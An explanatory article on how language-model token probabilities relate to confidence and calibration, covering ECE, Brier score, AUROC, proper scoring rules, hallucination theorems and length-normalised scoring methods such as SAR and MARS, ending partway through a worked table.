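# Token Likelihood, Meaning and the Calibration of Long Answers from Language Models

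## Token probabilities, confidence and calibration

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Calibration measures how well probabilities match frequencies, so 70% of the statements given 70% confidence should be correct. Statisticians studied calibration in weather forecasting long before language models existed. Applying it to language models is more complicated because they assign probabilities to tokens, but someone reading about a drug dose or a court ruling wants to know how likely the statement is to be true.

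Developers rarely publish figures on calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included a measurement of calibration, though all nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks. The technical report on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did include one.

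### From tokens to strings

Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Developers usually build it by byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains with small examples. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until there are tens of thousands of tokens. Most common words are a single token, and rarer words take several.

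Given the text so far, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is". Suppose only three tokens could follow, "Berlin", "located" and "a", with logits of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

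The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end. It can always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Temperature changes these probabilities. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of "Berlin" rises from 67% to 87%, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 51%. The ranking of the three tokens stays the same, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

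To get the probability of a whole string, one multiplies. The chain rule of probability gives, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is conditional on everything before it, so the formula does not assume that tokens are independent. If "Berlin" has probability 0.67, a full stop after it 0.90 and the end marker after that 0.95, then the answer "Berlin." has a sequence likelihood of 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.57. Over many samples at temperature 1, the model would write exactly that string about 57% of the time.

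### What calibration means

A confidence score is any number assigned to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. It can come from token probabilities, a percentage that the model writes out, or how often repeated samples agree. Checking the calibration of any of these scores requires each answer's score and a judgement of whether that answer was correct.

The formal condition, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state it, is

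$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The words "for every $p$" matter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this with a weather forecaster, an analogy they take from the statistician Philip Dawid. The least one could ask is that the forecaster's average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's condition asks for a match at each level of the forecast separately. An invented record of 100 days passes the weak test and fails the strict one:

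| Forecast chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days with rain | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

The average forecast of 50% matches the overall record, since it rained on 50 of the 100 days. But the forecaster's 80% forecasts are overconfident, because it rained on only 70% of those days, and the 20% forecasts are too low. A reliability diagram plots such a record, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

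Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. It is impossible to tell from a single answer whether 80% was the right confidence to assign it, just as one rainy day neither confirms nor refutes an 80% forecast of rain.

### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Three confidence scores for these answers show what the common measures detect. The graded score partly separates right answers from wrong ones, the flat score is 0.70 for every answer, and the inflated score is very high throughout but a little lower for the wrong answers.

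| Answers | Outcome | Graded score | Flat score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 6 and 7 | correct | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

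$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. With ten bins of equal width, the graded score places answers in two of them. The five answers at 0.90 are all correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Two of the five answers at 0.50 are correct, an accuracy of 0.40, so the gap is again 0.10 and the ECE is 0.10. The flat score places every answer in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is zero. The inflated scores all fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.978 and accuracy is 0.70, giving an ECE of about 0.28.

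The choice of bins affects the result. If one wide bin held all ten graded scores, their average would be 0.70, equal to the accuracy, and the two errors would cancel to give an ECE of zero. Researchers use different bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten with an equal number of predictions in each. Small differences between ECE figures from different papers therefore mean little.

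The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower values are better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 always gets 0.25. For the graded score, five answers contribute 0.01 each and five contribute 0.25 each, so the mean is 0.13. The flat score gets 0.21 and the inflated score gets 0.27.

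AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. With the graded score, the correct answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in the other six, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. The flat score ties on every pair and gets 0.50, the level of chance. The inflated score ranks the correct answer higher in all 21 pairs and gets 1.00.

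| Score | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, but it doesn't help someone who has time to check only three of them. With the inflated score, that person could find all three errors by checking the lowest-scored answers, though anyone who took 0.95 at face value would trust answers that are all wrong. The inflated score is also easier to fix. With enough answers whose correctness is known, one can learn to convert 0.99 to something near 1 and 0.95 to something near 0. Conversion can't help the flat score, because it gives the same number to right and wrong answers.

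A single figure can therefore mislead. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) points out that a ranking can use any real number, while calibration needs a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. The Brier score mixes the two properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into parts for calibration, resolution (how far the score separates groups with different accuracy) and the uncertainty of the outcomes. For the graded score, the sum is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.13. The flat score has no calibration error and no resolution, which leaves 0.21. It beats the inflated score on the Brier measure even though the inflated score carries far more information.

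### Proper scoring rules and pretraining

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is in. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the forecaster reports $r$. The expected Brier score is

$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2 = (r-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

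which is lowest at exactly $r = 0.7$. The square matters here. With the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be $0.7 - 0.4r$, and the forecaster would do best by reporting 100%. ECE is not proper either, since a forecaster with good information can throw it away, report the overall average every time and get an ECE of zero.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, uses a strictly proper rule. The model reads a passage from a huge collection of text, computes its distribution over the next token, and incurs a loss of $-\log p(v)$, where $v$ is the token that actually comes next. This is the cross-entropy loss. If token $v$ follows a given passage with true frequency $q(v)$, the expected loss is

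$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term, the entropy of $q$, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. In the 70% example, a predicted probability of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), while 0.9 gives 0.76.

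The Brier score is also strictly proper, but the logarithmic score is far more practical for text. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the logarithmic score needs only the probability of the string that occurred, whereas a Brier score for whole strings would need the probabilities of all possible strings. The logarithm also turns the chain rule's product into a sum, so the token losses add up to the loss for the string.

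A proper loss does not guarantee calibration, because no real model can represent every distribution or reach the lowest possible loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which logistic regression, a standard statistical method that minimises cross-entropy, is badly calibrated. The true probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 to 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve. Guo and colleagues (2017) tested image classifiers that were also trained on cross-entropy and found them overconfident. Once a network classified nearly all its training images correctly, training could still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. One network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. Dividing all its logits by a single temperature, fitted on separate images, reduced the error to 1.3% without changing any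 of the network's classifications.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower the expected loss. The graded score fails this test, since changing every 0.50 to 0.40 and every 0.90 to 1.00 would lower its Brier score from 0.13 to 0.12. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large networks end up near calibration because training would already have made such easy improvements. The old image classifiers improved in this way only on their small training sets, while current models train on so much data that lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new data. This argument is heuristic, but Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for pretrained language models by a simple calculation with the cross-entropy loss.

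The frequencies in these arguments describe how often text occurs. Pretraining optimizes the model to predict the next token in documents that people wrote, and the loss has no term for whether those documents are true.

### Why multiple choice is the easy case

On a multiple-choice question, predicting the next token is nearly the same task as predicting the correct answer. The prompt gives the question, lists the options under the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". In exam material, the next token is usually the letter of the correct option. Because the whole answer is one token, a researcher can read its probability as confidence. If A, B, C and D get probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the remaining 0.05 belongs to tokens that are not options. Dividing 0.60 by the options' total of 0.95 gives A a confidence of 0.63.

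Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must see the options before answering. Otherwise, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability even though both are correct. Labeling the options with letters avoids this because each answer can then be written in only one way. Even with letters, the format matters, and both accuracy and calibration dropped when they replaced an option with "none of the above".

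Much of the evidence depends on whether the researchers used a base model or an instruction-tuned one. A base model has only had pretraining, so its probabilities come directly from training on the cross-entropy loss. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on examples, preferences or rewards so that it answers requests. This further training often makes its calibration worse.

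Base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six of them on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. ECE ranged from 0.04 for the larger Qwen3 model, which answered 81% correctly, to 0.10 for the larger Gemma 3. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues treated each option's probability as a forecast, whereas Kadavath and colleagues computed ECE from the top option alone, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

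Similar probabilities can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, while answers from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, with similar probabilities were correct only 55% of the time. This comparison was possible only because the model could assign a probability to each listed option, and the paper left the calibration of longer answers as an open research problem.

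## Why the probability of a sentence is not the probability that it is true

The probability a model gives a string is a fairly good guide to whether it is correct when base models answer multiple-choice questions, but it is unreliable for free text. The same fact can be worded in many ways, and every additional token lowers the probability of the string. Many tokens also have nothing to do with facts, and the text that people write most often isn't always true.

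### One meaning, many strings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the model has five possible answers:

| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0.30 | Lyon |
| "Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.20 | Paris |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.15 | Paris |
| "Marseille" | 0.10 | Marseille |

The most likely string is "Lyon", which is wrong, but the most likely meaning is right because the three strings that name Paris have a total probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding would produce "Lyon" every time, while random sampling would give a correct answer 60% of the time. String probabilities are also poor confidence scores. For example, "The capital is Paris" has a probability of 0.15, a quarter of the probability of its meaning. Adding up the probabilities of strings that share a meaning would solve this, but those strings must first be identified.

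Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so a higher probability for one wording means less for the others. In their main example, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but "bathtub" is a much more common word and receives much of the probability, even though it isn't on the list. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.".

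One study tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes on 13 datasets, most of them multiple-choice. One method picked the most probable option. Another first divided each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt without the question, to offset the lower probability of rare phrases. With the largest GPT-3 model, the division raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a test of school science. But it lowered accuracy from 74% to 63% on the easier half of another science test.

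Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition between different wordings of an answer. In the COPA test, a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, such as why a bar closed. They reversed the questions so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause. In the original order, "it was 3:30AM" was about 55 times less likely than "it was 3 AM", though both are good explanations. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" was equally likely after either cause. Choosing by plain probability was more accurate on the reversed questions for four of the eight models, equally accurate for one and less accurate for three, including the largest. Rare wording lowers a string's probability, but on this test it did not often change which answer the model chose.

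Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competing wordings can change a model's choice. They cannot change it if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so the model would still choose "whirlpool bath". If the options in the French example were "Lyon", "Paris" and "Marseille", the probability outside them would be 0.35 and the gap only 0.05, so wording could decide the result, and in that example it does.

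When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and gave instruction-tuned models two worked examples, competition between wordings of the same answer could have affected at most 5% of the models' answers. But putting more probability on the options did not always make the models more accurate, and listing the options made some base models less accurate. A model can learn which strings are acceptable answers without getting better at choosing the correct one.

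### Every added token lowers the probability

Under the chain rule, an answer's sequence likelihood is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of twenty tokens has a likelihood of 0.12, and an answer of two hundred tokens has a likelihood of less than one in a billion. Some decline is reasonable, because a longer answer usually makes more claims that could be wrong. But if the two hundred tokens state ten independent facts, each with a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%. Almost all of the decline in likelihood comes from the number of word choices in the answer.

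In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the translation that a machine translation model rates highest among all possible ones. Translation systems normally use beam search, which keeps a small number of promising partial translations and drops the rest, so it can miss the highest-rated one. Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search instead. Adding a token always lowers a string's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete translation found so far.

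In one experiment, a model translated 2,169 sentences from English to German. For 51.8% of them, including almost all those longer than 40 tokens, the model gave the highest probability to an empty translation. A larger model still did so for 25.8% of the sentences. The ordinary search produced reasonable translations only because it failed to find these empty strings.

The most probable string can be both improbable and useless. Suppose a good translation has twenty tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, which gives it a sequence likelihood of about 0.0008. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the very start, the empty string is more probable than the translation. Sampling would still produce the empty string only about once in a thousand attempts.

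These translation models were small by current standards, and the 51.8% figure may not apply to other systems, though the product rule does. Stahlberg and Byrne also found that likelihood was a much better guide once they fixed the length. For about half of the test sentences, they made the exact search return a translation as long as the human one. Exact search then scored 37.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the human translation, compared with 37.0 for beam search. Part of that gain came from giving the search the right length, but it also stopped returning very short strings.

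### Likely text and true statements

Even among strings of equal length, much of a string's probability depends on which topic comes next, the order of topics and the choice of words. For example, a model asked about the German astronomer Johannes Kepler might begin with either of the following two sentences, whose probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | Starts with this topic | Uses this phrasing | Gives these facts | Product |
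|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kepler died in Regensburg in 1630" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.009 |
| "Kepler was an Italian astronomer" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.012 |

The second sentence is false but has a higher sequence likelihood than the first, which is true, because an answer about Kepler is far more likely to open with his nationality than with his death. Only the column for facts relates to whether the sentences are correct, and a sequence likelihood combines it with the other columns.

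Even a single-token completion can be true and have a low probability. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, gave a small model the words "A computer is not an". It assigned "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, because many other completions are also true and share the probability. After "A computer is an", where "airplane" would be false, the probability was 0.00003. Anyone who read 0.0055 as the model's confidence in the statement would reject a true statement. Comparing the two contexts gives the right result, since "airplane" is about 170 times likelier where it is true. When Richardson and colleagues adjusted for the number of plausible alternatives, the two figures rose to 0.58 and 0.001.

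A false statement can also be likely because it resembles things that people write. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so it is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model makes up such a sentence about a particular person, it is almost certainly false. Predicting text and generating true statements are therefore different goals, even though a model uses the same probabilities for both.

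Training text sometimes contains falsehoods. Suppose that 60% of the passages that answer a question repeat a popular myth. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.60. The model would then be perfectly calibrated to its training text but wrong about the world. Kalai and Vempala note that other researchers call errors learned in this way "imitative falsehoods". Holtzman and colleagues describe a related problem called reporting bias, in which a language model learns what people are likely to write on websites that are easy to collect. People rarely write what everyone already knows, so a model can give an obviously true sentence a low probability.

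### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

Kalai and Vempala ask what would happen if a model's training data contained nothing false and its probabilities were calibrated over facts. They begin with trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each token from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated token by token, because their probabilities come from counting which tokens follow each pair. Yet they write mostly gibberish, so calibrated token probabilities are no evidence that a model has learned any facts.

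Kalai and Vempala's own definition of calibration counts all sentences that state the same thing as one statement. A model is calibrated if, for every probability $z$, the statements that it produces with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in the language that supplied the training data. For simplicity, they assume that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt.

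The theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn from observations, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. The theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get a systematic fact wrong, such as that 572 is less than 120,523. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that the training data gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper that builds on the theorem, describes the second assumption as the lack of any reliable signal outside the observed text.

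Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 posts about lunches. Of these, 400 describe a lunch that no other post mentions, while the other 600 describe lunches that appear at least twice. The argument then has three steps:

1. About 40% of future posts will describe lunches that are missing from the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of the sample that appears exactly once. The reason is that if one takes a post at random from the 1,000, there is a 40% chance that its lunch appears nowhere in the other 999.
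2. A calibrated model must give about 40% of its probability to unseen lunches, because that is how often they occur in real posts.
3. The model has no way to tell which unseen lunches are real, and there are vastly more false combinations of person, food, place and day than true ones. Almost all of that 40% therefore goes to falsehoods.

The full result holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

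$\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training documents, $n$. $\text{Mis}$ is the model's miscalibration. $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements of the kind in question. When there is a lot of data and there are many more false statements than true ones, the last two terms are tiny, which leaves the monofact rate minus the miscalibration.

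The miscalibration term matters because a model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. A model that only repeated its training posts would never state a falsehood, but it would give all its probability to lunches that make up 60% of real posts. Its miscalibration would be at least 0.40, and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala say that their theorem does not make errors inevitable, since further training can reduce them while making calibration somewhat worse. The theorem also does not explain every error. References to published papers tend to appear in several places, so their monofact rate should be low. When models invent references, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

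Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship. It is difficult to measure in ordinary text, where each fact has many wordings, so they used film records that list actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year in a fixed format. They trained simple models on 10,000 records each to predict each item from the one before it. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration rose as well.

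They then deliberately miscalibrated language models fine-tuned on short biographies by repeating a small part of the training data, as little as 5%, which makes a model overconfident about those examples. This cut the rate of false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The experiments are small, but they show the predicted trade-off, in which a worse-calibrated model makes fewer false statements.

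The theorem also limits how much we can learn from an answer's likelihood about whether it is true. If nothing in the training data distinguishes a report of a real lunch that the data doesn't include from a report of an invented one, any difference between their probabilities is due to chance. Adjusting for length or wording can't turn that difference into evidence of which report is true.

### When likelihood does track truth

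Many facts appear often in training data or follow from patterns, and for these, likelihood should help separate true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. They use a base model as a classifier that accepts every string whose probability is above a fixed threshold, and test it on equal numbers of valid statements from the training distribution and falsehoods drawn at random. When the model is close to calibrated and there are far more possible falsehoods than truths, its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in classification. So if such a model writes falsehoods 4% of the time, its string probabilities can misclassify no more than about 2% of the test. However, random falsehoods are easy to reject, whereas a user has to judge the wrong answers that the model gives enough probability to write.

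Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested that harder case. They compared methods of estimating confidence on general-knowledge questions with short answers (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and small programming tasks (HumanEval). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table gives their results for plain sequence likelihood:

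| Model | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | GSM8K AUROC | HumanEval AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

On TriviaQA, likelihood ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than chance for all four models. Qwen3-4B did this well (AUROC 0.85). The larger Llama model did no better than the smaller one, so size alone does not explain the difference. On the programming tasks, none of the results is clearly different from chance, given a margin of about five points. All these models are small, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones. Still, Ou and colleagues tested 16 methods on direct answers and, averaging over all their measures, ranked sequence likelihood second, behind two methods that compare repeated samples.

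Like the inflated score in the ten-answer example, the scores for Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA ranked answers better than chance but were poorly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.52. Averaging over the tokens to adjust for length improved the ranking slightly, to an AUROC of 0.71, but worsened the calibration, to an ECE of 0.74.

The calibration errors went in both directions. Judging from the other figures for Qwen3-1.7B, it answered only about a fifth of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.52 means that the probabilities of its short answers were far too high. When the same model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, it got about 70% of the problems right. Likelihood ranked these answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71, but the ECE was 0.69. With 70% of answers correct, an error that large is possible only if nearly every string had a probability close to zero, as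 one would expect from a product over many tokens. A rule that lowered the model's confidence enough for its short answers would make its confidence in the long ones even less accurate.

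## Correcting token probabilities for length and wording

Several methods try to correct sequence likelihood by combining the token probabilities of the model's existing answer differently, without generating a second answer. The simplest method averages these probabilities, so that long answers no longer score close to zero. More elaborate methods try to separate the probabilities that concern facts from those that concern wording.

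### Averaging over the tokens

The length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it, an answer of $n$ tokens scores

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is 1 divided by this number, so the two rank answers identically.

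The average removes the worst effect of length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the answer has twenty tokens or two hundred. The average also stops an empty translation from scoring higher than a good one. A good translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 scores 0.7, while an empty one whose only token is an end marker with a probability of 0.001 scores 0.001.

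But Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *MARS* that the result is no longer a probability. Four two-token answers with a probability of 0.25 each would all score 0.5, and these scores add up to 2.

Averaging can also hide an error. Suppose a model writes a biographical answer with the wrong year of birth. The model assigned that year a probability of 0.05, because it divided its probability among many years, and assigned every other token 0.95.

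| Tokens in the answer | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.011 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.92 |

The improbable year lowers the score a lot in the five-token answer but very little in the longer ones. A correct thirty-token answer with less predictable wording, where every token has a probability of 0.85, would score 0.85 and rank below the thirty-token answer with the wrong year.

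Tests on short answers give mixed results. Ou and colleagues found that averaging slightly improved the ranking for one small model on TriviaQA. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested four instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA and a set of science questions. Normalising for length lowered the average AUROC from 0.675 to 0.644.

### Weighting tokens by their importance

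One response is to give the year more weight than the words around it. In an example from Duan and colleagues, someone asks a model what you get when you divide an object's mass by its volume, and it answers "density of an object". Only "density" answers the question, yet much of the uncertainty came from the token "of". When they examined an older base model's answers to questions about short passages, they found that most tokens contributed little to the meaning but together accounted for most of the uncertainty.

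Their method, SAR, measures a token's relevance by deleting it. A separate model rates how similar two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1. If $g_t$ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without token $t$, each read together with the question, then the token's relevance is $1 - g_t$. Dividing by the total relevance gives weights that add up to 1:

$$r_t = \frac{1 - g_t}{\sum_{s}(1 - g_s)}, \qquad \text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t \log p_t$$

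TokenSAR measures uncertainty, so lower is better. Its negative exponential, $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}}$, is a weighted geometric mean of the token probabilities, $\prod_t p_t^{\,r_t}$. With equal weights of $1/n$, this is the length-normalised likelihood.

MARS, the method of Bakman and colleagues, is also a weighted geometric mean, but half of the total weight is always shared equally:

$$\text{MARS} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t^{\,w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{2n} + \frac{u_t}{2}$$

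The importance values $u_t$ add up to 1. Bakman and colleagues calculate them by hiding part of the answer and using a model trained to compare answers to check whether the remainder still answers the question equally well. They hide whole phrases because the parts of a name belong together. Once a model has written "Shake", the next token, "speare", is almost certain, so it carries little information about whether Shakespeare is the right answer. To save time, they trained a small network to find the phrases and estimate their importance in one pass.

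If the wrong year carries all the importance in the thirty-token answer, MARS gives 0.21 instead of 0.86, and $e^{-\text{TokenSAR}}$ gives 0.05.

The measured gains are smaller than this example suggests. Bakman and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Compared with the length-normalised likelihood, MARS raised AUROC by an average of about 0.03. The largest gain was from 0.68 to 0.74, for Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA. On 415 medical questions, AUROC rose only from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that the medical answers were harder to score because they needed explanations several sentences long.

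Duan and colleagues also combined token weighting with a comparison of several sampled answers. This comparison raises an answer's confidence if other probable answers have a similar meaning. All scores in the table use five samples per question.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.644 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.675 |
| Token weighting (TokenSAR) | 0.678 |
| Comparison of samples | 0.727 |
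| Token weighting and comparison (SAR) | 0.724 |

Token weighting did better than length-normalised likelihood but only barely better than plain sequence likelihood. Comparing answers produced nearly all of the full method's improvement. Token weighting and answer comparison did complement each other on one older base model, where each had an AUROC of 0.723 alone and the combination had 0.748.

Weighting works well when an answer depends on one word. If an answer states ten equally important facts, each gets a tenth of the weight. If one fact has a probability of 0.05 and the other nine have 0.95, the weighted geometric mean is 0.71, so the error is again hard to see. Weights also can't explain why an important token is improbable. The probability may be split between conflicting facts, or between different words for the same fact.

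### Subtracting the usual effect of length

Length-normalised likelihood can also depend on length, but in the opposite direction from the plain product. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured this in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, using translations by Llama 3.1 8B. Longer translations looked more uncertain by sequence likelihood and less uncertain by perplexity, though translation quality changed little with length.

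Their correction fits a straight line that predicts an answer's uncertainty $u$ from its number of tokens $n$, and keeps only the difference:

$$\hat{u} = \alpha n + \beta, \qquad u_{\text{corrected}} = u - \hat{u}$$

The question then becomes whether an answer is more uncertain than other answers of its length. Suppose the fitted line for $-\log p(y \mid x)$, the negative logarithm of the sequence likelihood, is $0.2n + 3$. Three invented answers show how the ranking changes:

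| Answer | Tokens | $-\log p$ | Average per token | Expected for this length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6.4 | 0.32 | 7.0 | −0.6 |
| B | 40 | 11.6 | 0.29 | 11.0 | +0.6 |
| C | 40 | 10.0 | 0.25 | 11.0 | −1.0 |

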